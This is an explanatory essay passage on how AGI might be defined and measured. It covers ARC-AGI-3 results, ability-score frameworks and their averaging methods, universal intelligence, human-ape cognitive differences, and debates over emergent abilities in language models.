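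How to interpret Astra's score also depends on what it would have learned from practice. In 2019 Chollet distinguished knowledge about a task, which a test should control for, from knowledge about how to learn, which he regards as part of intelligence. If Astra learned only tricks for ARC-style games, its score reflects OpenAI's training on those games rather than greater intelligence. If it learned how to explore any unfamiliar situation and work out what matters, training made it more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Testing it on an unfamiliar task that looks nothing like ARC-AGI-3 would show which it learned.

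Astra's other results give little sign of a general improvement. TNW reports that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced. It gained about 80 points on a ranking of long knowledge-work tasks but lost about as many on a test weighted by economic value. These tests mostly measure what a model can already do, so a better learner wouldn't necessarily score higher. But the results show that a large advance on a test of learning can come with very little overall change on tests of paid work.

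### ARC Prize's verdict on Astra

ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but doesn't claim it is AGI. According to TNW, Knoop says they don't have the evidence to call it AGI yet. In 2024, Chollet also called o3's result a "step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

The main reason is that the games are closed and deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and the designers chose a goal for every level. Someone starting a new job has to deal with colleagues who change their minds, conflicting instructions, and results that may not be clear for months. Learning a trade also takes far longer than playing one of the games, where the median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

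This caution is consistent with ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test only a tiny part of that range. A system that fails them isn't AGI, but one that passes may still be unable to learn other skills as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after Astra's success.

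### Can a test that keeps changing define AGI?

ARC Prize is already considering what should come next. Critics may see this as a test that no machine will ever be allowed to pass. Chollet can reply that he has changed the tests but not his definition of intelligence, just as a school can replace a leaked exam without changing what it means to know the subject.

But passing an ARC-AGI test hasn't been a reliable sign of general intelligence. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a system with human-level performance on ARC-AGI-1 could learn, from a few examples, a wide range of tasks that normally require human intelligence, though he admitted that this was highly speculative. Models now score above 90% on that test, yet in January 2026 he and his colleagues still thought that AI reasoning was tied to what models already knew. Perhaps the prediction was wrong, or perhaps the models passed in a way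 he hadn't intended.

Chollet has also proposed a criterion that doesn't depend on any one test. He says AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". Each new ARC-AGI test is another attempt to find such tasks. If many clever people tried for years and failed, that would be strong evidence that AGI had arrived.

Chollet's criterion is awkward as a threshold, though. A failed search doesn't prove that no such task exists, because the designers might have run out of ideas or money. And a machine that learned almost everything faster than people do still wouldn't count as AGI if it had one odd blind spot, as people have with optical illusions.

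The next test may not fit the criterion either. ARC Prize is exploring how to measure open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves, neither of which is easy for regular humans. A machine that failed such a test might still learn as well as an ordinary person, so the test would measure ability beyond the human level in ARC Prize's own definition.

The tasks can change while the threshold stays the same, just as a driving test can use different roads and keep the same standard. A fixed threshold for AGI would need a stated range of tasks, a way of choosing new ones after a model's training has ended, and a level of efficiency that counts as passing. ARC-AGI-3 set that level at matching human action efficiency on average across the private games. Astra reached it with the Provider Adapter on the games ARC Prize used, so if Astra isn't AGI, the range of tasks was too narrow.

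## Human mental abilities as the yardstick

ARC-AGI-3 uses only one kind of task, unfamiliar video games. Psychologists test people on many more, from retelling a story to judging whether two rhythms are the same, and have studied for over a century how the results are related. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) draws on this work to define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities and scores machines on each, and GPT-5 got 57% overall.

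### The theory behind the scores

The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based on how large groups of people score on many different tests. Someone who does well on one test tends to do well on the rest, but some scores are more closely related than others. A person who can repeat a long list of digits can probably also repeat a long list of words, but their skill at rotating shapes in their head is harder to predict. Psychologists use a statistical method called factor analysis to find a small number of underlying abilities that would explain these patterns.

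The theory arranges abilities in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as finding the way through a maze on paper. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as visual processing. The top layer is general intelligence, or *g*, which accounts for the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this scheme.

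Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Kevin McGrew, a leading writer on the theory, adapted the broad abilities into ten categories worth ten points each:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Recognising letters, understanding documents, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
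| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly, without inventing things | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and videos | 0 | 4 |
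| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple things fast | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability's ten points are divided among narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning, and working out what other people know. It got half marks for finding the rule behind a pattern and none for adaptation. The test of adaptation is a card game in which the player must sort cards by an unstated rule, learning only whether each choice was right.

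The largest gap is in storing long-term memories. Typical tests are recalling an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day, or the ending of a draft novel from the day before. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 could do this to any useful extent, so users had to explain the background again in every conversation. GPT-5 also scored zero for avoiding invented facts and for visual reasoning, and it did no better than GPT-4 on speed. Both models could read, write and calculate quickly, but they were slow at tasks that involved sounds, pictures or a mouse, or couldn't do them at all.

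Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than publishing a fixed exam with an answer key. Anyone can try the tasks on a machine, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train a machine specifically to pass, but two careful graders could reach different totals.

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, the writer Benjamin Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 in a harness would beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, but doubted it would reach 100%. The newest models would almost certainly do better still. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, worked out the rules of unfamiliar games from feedback, which is close to the adaptation GPT-5 lacked. But full marks for adaptation would add only one point to the total.

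### Ten scores and one zero

Adding up the points gives the ordinary (arithmetic) mean of the ten abilities, so a strength in one makes up for a weakness in another. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, allows much less of this. Suppose a machine scores 100% on nine abilities and only the tenth varies:

| Tenth ability | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
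|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63% |
| 0% | 90% | 0% |

A missing ability takes ten points off the arithmetic mean but reduces the geometric mean to zero, however high the other scores are.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn that it can mislead. A machine that scored 90% but had no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They compare such a mind to an engine whose worst part limits its power, and therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

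Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed changing the average itself. He argues that human abilities depend on one another, since reasoning, for example, needs working memory, so excellence in one area can't replace another. He uses a family of means in which a number, *p*, controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. If the ten scores are s₁ to s₁₀, then

mean = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p).

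When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest of the ten scores as *p* becomes very negative. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%.

These figures depend on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero makes the mean zero whenever *p* is zero or below, so he replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, in effect a millionth of the human level. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had chosen a billionth, it would have been about 8%.

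The geometric mean also exaggerates small improvements from zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% instead of 0% on memory storage but is otherwise identical. By the published scores, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, and its geometric mean from 0% to 54%. He sees such jumps as evidence of how much the weakest ability holds a system back. That may be true of memory, but the formula would produce the same jump for any ability that started at zero, regardless of its importance.

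Scores also depend on where one ability ends and the next begins. GPT-5's six points for auditory processing include zeros for rhythm and musical judgment. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within each ability as well, GPT-5's auditory score falls almost to zero. The same rule would give a near-zero auditory score to a person who follows every conversation but has no ear for music.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes using thresholds instead of averages. A system reaches a level only if it clears a threshold in every family of abilities, and its score in each family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family. A missing ability therefore disqualifies a system without producing odd totals, though someone still has to choose the thresholds.

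The choice of mean does not affect when AGI arrives under Hendrycks and colleagues' own definition. They require a total score of 100%, and because no ability can score more than 100%, any mean reaches that total only when all ten abilities do. The dispute is about how far away AGI is, and it would affect whether a system counts as AGI only if people began to accept a lower score, such as 90%.

However, requiring all ten abilities is very strict. A deaf mathematician would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. It might be more reasonable to count a missing sense as a gap and disqualify only systems that can't retain anything new. Even that is debatable, since people with severe amnesia can still reason and hold a conversation,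 and we can't decide which abilities are essential by choosing a formula for averaging the scores.

### How "Levels of AGI" brings labour back in

Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave work out of their definition, which they say is about "human-level AI" and not "economy-level AI". It covers the abilities that educated adults commonly have, and excludes physical skills and the special knowledge of any occupation. They don't offer the score as a forecast of automation. They use the name "Replacement AI" for machines that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and they think such machines could arrive before or after AGI.

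Labour has a larger place in the grid in "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), published two years earlier. The paper compares nine existing definitions and derives six principles from them. Among other things, a definition should concern what a system can do, not the process behind it, so AGI needn't think as people do or be conscious. It should cover both generality and performance. It should require mental skills, including learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. It should also describe a series of levels instead of a single endpoint.

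The other two principles relate to work. One is that the tasks should be ones that people value in real life, whether for economic, social or artistic reasons. Paid work is an obvious source of such tasks, and OpenAI's GDPval later drew on it. The other is that a system should be judged by its potential, whether or not it is deployed, so a machine capable of replacing workers would qualify even if laws or customs prevented it from replacing any.

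The choice of comparison group also ties the measure to work. Above the lowest level, Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, whereas Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Hardly anyone in a representative sample could translate Portuguese into Finnish, so a program with a small dictionary might beat 99% of the sample, but it would come last among people who know both languages. Since people often acquire such skills for a job, the median skilled adult is often someone who does the task for a living.

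Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI", which matches the median skilled adult, fits most earlier definitions of AGI. They expect job displacement to become a risk at the next level, "Expert AGI", which begins at the 90th percentile. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter one level higher, at the 99th percentile. So on their account, AGI could exist for some time before it met the charter's definition.

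That placement seems too high. A cheap machine at the median of skilled accountants would do better work than half of them, which would surely give employers a reason to replace them. The charter requires machines to outperform humans at most work, which needn't mean beating all but the best 1%. But Morris and colleagues are right that the level of performance matters for employment, because a machine can have a full range of abilities and still be too unreliable to replace anyone.

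"Levels of AGI" separates what a system can do from how much freedom people give it. In its scheme, people could use a very capable system only as a consultant that answers when asked, or let it run a whole project while they give advice. A society could therefore build AGI and still leave people in charge of all the work.

### DeepMind's battery of faculties

In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and two of her co-authors, began to work out the tests that the grid had left unspecified. Their ten faculties overlap with the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, but theirs include attention, social cognition, metacognition (knowing what one knows and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses, as separate faculties. They treat speed as a separate measurement because it depends partly on hardware.

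In Burnell and colleagues' method, researchers first test a system on private tasks for each faculty, then give people the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same tools. Finally, they compare the results in a profile of each faculty, with no overall score, so strengths can't hide weaknesses. A system that lags behind people in any faculty doesn't match the generality of human intelligence, and Burnell and colleagues expect it to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

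Most people would fall short of the human median on at least one of the ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all ten (½ to the power of ten). If they rose and fell together perfectly, half of all people would. Human abilities are related but far from perfectly, so the true figure lies somewhere in between. A machine that beat the median on all ten would have more even abilities than the typical adult.

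Nobody can yet say how close any machine is to matching human mental abilities. Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for three imaginary systems, and say good tests are scarce for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

A human test score is useful mainly because we can infer the person's other abilities from it. Someone who can't recognise letters can't write an essay, so one short test can rule out many other abilities. This inference fails for GPT-4, which got no points for recognising letters and full marks for writing. It processed text in chunks instead of letter by letter, so this weakness hardly affected its prose.

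The same problem applies to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as a whole. Psychologists derived its categories from differences between people, and machines' abilities may not divide the same way. Morris and colleagues warned that researchers would have to check whether psychological tests were suitable for computers before relying on those tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without reference to the psychologists who had already defined it. In psychology, *g* describes a pattern in the scores of many people, so ten scores from one machine can't show whether it has anything similar. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found machines' abilities to be closely related to the amount of computing used to train them. That could produce a common factor among machines, but it would reflect the scale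 of their training and have little to do with human *g*.

Defenders of these tests have a good reply to part of this criticism. Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities separately because they don't assume that strength in one implies strength in another. This is how they found the mismatch between GPT-4's handling of letters and its writing. Some tests can also show what a machine can do without a theory of how its mind works, since a machine that can retell yesterday's story, for example, must have remembered it.

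This works when the test is a sample of something people care about. It works less well for the card game, because sorting cards has little use in itself. People who fail at the game may have wider trouble changing their approach, but a developer could train a machine to play it perfectly without making it flexible at anything else. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

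Machines can also pass a test by unusual means. A model with a search engine can look up historical events, which turns a test of memory into a test of searching. Instead of storing memories, a model can reread a very long record of earlier conversations every time it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't accept them as substitutes for the missing ability. This seems to conflict with the principle that only results matter, since a person who relies on a diary still keeps her appointments. But their best argument is also about results. They say that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and stops working when a job builds up information over days or weeks. If so, a test of memory should last for weeks, and a model that passes it with a workaround should get the points.

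The objection therefore weakens high scores as evidence more than low ones. A high score on a human test may not predict how well the machine does anything else. But a model that can't remember what its user said yesterday has a real gap in its abilities, however it works internally.

### AGI without a leap or a lost job

Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a machine that scored 99 out of 100 and lacked only the point for rhythm would become AGI once an update enabled it to keep a beat. The update would not make it more capable of doing anyone's job, except perhaps in music, and nobody would call it a new step in intelligence.

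The last missing ability could also be a more important one, such as long-term memory storage. Adding it to a machine that had every other ability might produce a system that learned from each day's work, and the change could be dramatic. Morris and colleagues think the ability to learn new skills may speed up progress towards the next level. So under a definition based on a list of abilities, AGI could arrive gradually or abruptly, depending on which ability comes last and how suddenly it appears.

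It is similarly unclear whether a machine with all ten abilities would be employed. A new graduate may have them all and still be unable to do a surgeon's job or a plumber's. The machine could probably learn many jobs, as the graduate could, but someone would have to teach it, trust it and find it cheaper than a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality alone isn't enough to transform society, because a technology also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to other inventions.

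## Whether intelligence advances in steps: humans, apes and jumps in AI test scores

The leap reading assumes that intelligence has steps, and that a mind on one step differs in kind from a mind on the step below. An abrupt arrival of AGI would not by itself support this assumption. People who believe in such steps usually point to the difference between humans and other apes, or to sudden jumps in AI test scores. This section starts with a measure of intelligence that has no steps.

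### Universal intelligence: a scale without steps

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, also helped to produce the best-known mathematical definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a formula that gives any agent, whether a person, an animal or a program, a single number:

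universal intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The Σ means we work out 2^(−K) × V for every possible environment and add up the results. An environment is anything in which the agent can act, observe what happens and receive rewards, as long as a computer could simulate its rules. Chess and betting on coin tosses are two examples.

V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards add up to at most 1, so V is always between 0 and 1.

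K is the complexity of the environment, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string typically needs a program about as long as the string itself. The weight 2^(−K) halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

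Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test will answer 10. A more complicated formula also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 but continues with 58, and nobody thinks 58 is the intelligent answer. The weighting therefore gives higher scores to agents that expect the world to be simple until they learn otherwise.

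Here is an invented example with only three environments:

| Environment | K | Weight | V for a learner | V for a chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 3 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Maze | 5 | 1/32 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.6/32 ≈ 0.131, and the chess program scores 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001. The learner is over a hundred times as intelligent on this measure, though it plays chess very badly. Legg and Hutter similarly conclude that Deep Blue would score very low.

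They also rank some simple agents. An agent that acts at random does worst, apart from any that fail on purpose. One that remembers which action brought a reward after each observation does better, and one that remembers the last two rounds does better still. None of these can handle a game in which the player can either rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a tiny reward or climb it for no reward and get a larger one on the way down. An agent that considers only its next reward stays at the bottom, while one that plans two moves ahead climbs. The highest-ranked agent is AIXI, an imaginary agent that no computer could run. It considers every environment it might be in and always chooses the best action.

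Humans are somewhere in between, but Legg and Hutter don't know where. They suspect that people might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. The human level is one point on the scale, and nothing in the formula marks it out. Other possible agents score just above and just below it. For example, an agent could toss a biased coin before it starts, then act like a person if the coin lands heads and at random if it lands tails. Its score would be between those of a person and a random agent, and changing the bias could move it as close to the human score as we like.

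This shows that the scale is continuous, but it doesn't show that minds vary continuously. The coin-tossing agent is fully human on some days and mindless on others, so it isn't a half-intelligent mind. Real minds could still be clustered at a few points on the scale, with wide gaps between them. A change in kind could also look small on the scale. Planning ahead is a different way of thinking from repeating whatever worked last time, but an agent that learns to plan just moves further up the scale.

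*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify their formula. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter admit that a different choice of language can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expect this to matter little for very intelligent agents. As with Chollet's formula, nobody can calculate an exact score for anything, so Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate the measure in a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The measure is useful here mainly because it shows that a coherent definition of general intelligence doesn't need a step at the human level, but finding out whether minds come in steps requires evidence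 from actual minds.

### Humans and other apes

The standard example of a leap in intelligence is the one that separates humans, who have built particle accelerators and written constitutions, from chimpanzees, which use simple tools. Darwin nevertheless wrote in 1871 that the difference between human and animal minds was "one of degree and not of kind". But Penn (2011), in *why are we so odd?!*, quotes him calling the difference "enormous" and saying that it would remain immense even if people had improved an ape as much as they improved the wolf in turning it into the dog.

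In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) accept that humans evolved gradually from other animals but argue, against Darwin, that this biological continuity hides a deep discontinuity between human and animal minds. They think humans are much better at reasoning about relations like a physical symbol system, which builds structures out of symbols and changes them by rules. Someone who understands "Ann lent Ben money" can also understand "Ben lent Ann money", because the rule for combining the words doesn't depend on who Ann and Ben are. People can also compare one relation with another, as when they see that a password is to an account what a key is to a door.

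The summary of *Darwin's mistake* describes this as a discontinuity "in the degree to which" humans and other animals can approximate such a system. This makes the disagreement with Darwin less sharp than it first seems. Penn and colleagues only have to claim that humans have far more of the ability than animals do, not that animals have none. Whether we call that a difference in degree or in kind seems to depend partly on how wide a gap must be to count as a difference in kind.

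The biologist Deric Bownds describes other researchers' replies to them as mainly "vigorous opposition", with some support (*Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?*, 2008). Several critics pointed to flexible reasoning about relations in dolphins and birds.

In one reply, *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), Thomas Suddendorf argues instead that human minds seem discontinuous with animal minds because all our closest relatives have died out. If other species of early human were still alive, we might be able to line up living minds from chimpanzee to human without any large gap. Similarly, if every language model between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra had vanished without a record, someone comparing the two might conclude that a completely new kind of intelligence had appeared. Suddendorf also thinks it is too early to conclude that one trait explains everything that separates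 humans from other animals.

His explanation is hard to dismiss, but it doesn't settle the matter by itself, because extinct species could have filled the gap evenly or mostly been close to one end of it.

### What young children and apes can do

If humans simply had more general intelligence than other apes, they should be better at every kind of mental task from an early age. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same broad set of tests to large numbers of chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. Children of that age can't read and haven't been to school, so they have had much less chance than adults to learn from other people. Some tests were about the physical world, and others were about dealing with other individuals.

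In a study comparing children with two ape species, the children and the chimpanzees had very similar skills in dealing with the physical world, but the children had better social skills than both ape species. *Social cognitive skills unique to humans* (Bownds, 2007) quotes the researchers' conclusion that this contradicts the idea that humans just have more "general intelligence". The researchers think humans have a special set of social skills that develop early and let children take part in a culture and exchange knowledge with others.

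These results are good evidence against a human advantage over apes in every ability at age two and a half. They are weaker evidence about adults, because abilities such as long-term planning might separate humans from apes only later in development. The comparison may also favour the children. Legg and Hutter point out that humans design animal intelligence tests, which may therefore suit human senses and motives. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell. A child may also understand a human tester more easily than an ape does, which would matter most in the social tests.

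### Brain size and culture

Brain size alone may not explain why humans achieve more than apes. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, so the difference could be one of degree, though a large one, with humans having more of whatever apes think with. But children of two and a half, whose brains are already more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's, were not clearly ahead in the physical tests, as they should have been if a larger brain improved every ability. Perhaps most of the extra brain serves language and social learning, or perhaps its benefits take years of learning to appear.

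The other explanation is that humans accumulate knowledge. Seed and Tomasello (2010) argue that all primates perceive the same basic world of objects in space, and that uniquely human skills probably evolved recently, along with our cultural way of life. Lupyan, in *Taking symbols for granted?*, asks whether the discontinuity that Penn and colleagues describe comes from external symbol systems. If it does, some of what looks like a more powerful brain results from learning to use words and numerals that earlier people invented.

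A small difference in how well individuals learn from one another could produce a very large difference in what their groups achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two groups each add 5 new techniques per generation for every 100 they already have. The first group forgets 10 in every 100 because the young copy their elders badly, so its stock shrinks by 5% per generation until hardly any techniques are left. The second group copies a little better and forgets only 3 in every 100, so its stock grows by 2% per generation and after 500 generations is about 20,000 times its original size.

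Achievement can leap without a similar leap in individual minds. If one group cracked nuts and the other built cities, their newborns might still be almost the same, apart from being slightly better or worse at copying. An observer who saw the two groups might wrongly assume that the city builders had far better brains.

This model is simplified, and human minds surely differ from those of chimpanzees in more than how accurately they copy, since a chimpanzee that grows up among people doesn't learn to do accounts. But the model does show why particle accelerators and constitutions are poor evidence of how much more intelligent one human is than one ape, because no single person could have produced either without thousands of years of other people's work.

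### Quality superintelligence

Some people expect future AI to be as far above us in intelligence as we are above chimpanzees. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a quality superintelligence. *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, summarises his definition as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". Bostrom distinguishes this from speed superintelligence, which thinks as we do but much faster, and collective superintelligence, which gets its power from large numbers of minds working together.

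The difference matters because speed and numbers don't seem to help with everything. A chimpanzee couldn't understand a mortgage in a thousand years, and neither could a thousand chimpanzees. If a quality superintelligence is possible, it may understand ideas that no number of people could, however long they had. That would be the clearest case of a leap in intelligence, though it would go beyond the human level rather than up to it.

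The writer Magnus Vinding calls the comparison with chimpanzees a deceptive analogy. In *Consciousness*, he also argues that a machine without consciousness couldn't observe for itself what conscious states are like, and that a science of the mind needs such observations. If he is right, such a machine could be far above us in most fields and still be unable to do something every person can. Its advantage over people would then be less one-sided than the advantage people are supposed to have over chimpanzees.

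The human side of the analogy also has a problem. If culture accounts for much of our advantage over chimpanzees, the closest equivalent in AI would be a system that was much better at accumulating and sharing knowledge. A million copies of a program that immediately learned whatever any one of them discovered might outdo humanity as thoroughly as humanity outdoes chimpanzees, even if no copy were more intelligent than a good engineer. In Bostrom's terms, this would be a collective superintelligence. The analogy therefore gives less support to the prediction that AI will have thoughts we can't understand than to the prediction that it could become vastly more powerful than we are.

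The step from ape to human is also a single example, and it doesn't imply that there is another step above us. Some people, including the physicist David Deutsch, think there can't be one, because a mind either can explain everything or can't. Legg and Hutter's scale does have room above humans, since AIXI gets the highest possible score, but the formula doesn't show whether a higher score would bring new kinds of thought or just fewer mistakes.

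One way to test whether a machine's intelligence differs from ours in quality or only in speed would be to ask it to explain its discoveries. If experts could follow an explanation after ten years of study, the machine might only be faster than they are. If they could check that its predictions were right but never understood why, even with patient teaching, that would be some evidence of a difference in quality, though the machine might just be bad at teaching.

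### Do abilities appear suddenly in language models?

Researchers can build a series of AI models that differ only in size and test each one, which they can't do with apes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the claim by Wei and colleagues in 2022 that some abilities are "emergent", meaning that models do no better than chance at a task until they reach a certain size, above which they do much better. These abilities include reasoning in several steps, some kinds of coding, and translating after seeing only a few examples in the prompt. If this is right, making a model bigger can suddenly give it a new ability, which sounds like a step in intelligence.

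In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the scoring rule often creates the jump. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the steps succeed independently, their chances multiply, as they would in a freelance project with ten parts:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.6% |
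| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

As the model's accuracy on each step improves from 0.50 to 0.70, its score on the whole task barely changes, and a researcher might conclude that it can't do the task at all. Between 0.80 and 0.95, the score rises from 11% to 60%, though the model has only gone from making a mistake in one step out of five to making one in twenty.

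A pass mark has an even stronger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score that rises smoothly as models get bigger, while the test reports only whether that score is above some threshold. The reported result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced such scoring rules with ones that give partial credit, most of the supposed jumps turned into smooth curves.

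### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different stages of training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. As well as counting right answers, it measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer, and the model's Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in its probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. If a model gives each of four options a probability of 25%, its Brier score is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. If it gives 70% to the right answer and 10% to each of the others, its score falls to 0.12. The probability and the Brier score can both improve gradually, so they should show any slow progress that counting right answers would hide.

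They showed the same pattern as the ordinary scores. Performance began to improve only after the model's training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain level. The researchers therefore suggest defining emergent abilities by training loss instead of model size, so that an ability counts as emergent if models with a lower loss have it and models with a higher loss don't.

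*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, also lists tasks that still show jumps, including a type of arithmetic and translation from French to English. It criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide whether a jump was sharp enough to count as emergence. For example, four models of increasing size might score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The formula divides the total rise (85 points) by the median step between neighbouring models (10 points) to get 8.5. This is too low to count, though most people would call the last step, from 20% to 90%, a jump.

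Other researchers have looked for changes inside the models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found sudden breaks at the same point in several continuous measures of a model's output, including the length of its words and changes in its vocabulary. A scoring rule couldn't easily produce this, since none of these measures has a pass mark. But the models were small, and what happens in them may not happen in large ones. (Schaeffer and colleagues had themselves allowed that some real discontinuities could exist.)

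*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that new abilities appear abruptly but at unpredictable times. Two models of the same size, trained in the same way from different random starting points, can differ in whether they acquire an ability. The researchers also traced some abilities to a few attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it uses. By intervening in those heads, they could make an ability appear earlier than it otherwise would have. This is better evidence of a real step than a curve of test scores, because it identifies something in the model that causes the change.

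Training loss falls smoothly as models get bigger, even when test scores jump. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* describes a theory that reconciles these findings, in which a model learns thousands of separate skills, each abruptly but at different times, so the total looks smooth. If a model learned 10,000 equally important skills one by one, each would be a sudden gain for anyone who needed it but would add only 0.01% to the total. Such steps are real but much too small to be what people mean by a leap to AGI.

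Even a real jump in test scores may not be a jump in the ability the test is supposed to measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites researchers who explain the supposed emergent abilities as a combination of memory, knowledge of language, and learning from the examples in the prompt. It also suggests that the best way to score a task depends partly on what counts as mastering it. For example, a learner who multiplies two long numbers and gets nine out of ten digits right deserves partial credit, but the answer is still wrong.

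An employer usually cares whether the whole job is done correctly. A program that completes a ten-step job 11% of the time is a nuisance, but one that succeeds 60% of the time may save money if its mistakes are easy to spot. A smooth improvement in ability could therefore cause a sudden rise in the amount of work machines can take over. People who think of AGI as a substitute for labour could see an abrupt change even if people waiting for a new kind of intelligence saw no sign of one.

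### o3's jump and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known jump on a test of learning came in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's original set of grid puzzles. Chollet, quoted by Willison, noted that scores had taken four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, a version of o3 that used 172 times as much computing power scored 87.5%.

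The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows a steadier rise over the same period. For each model, Epoch AI combines at least four test scores, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks, into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

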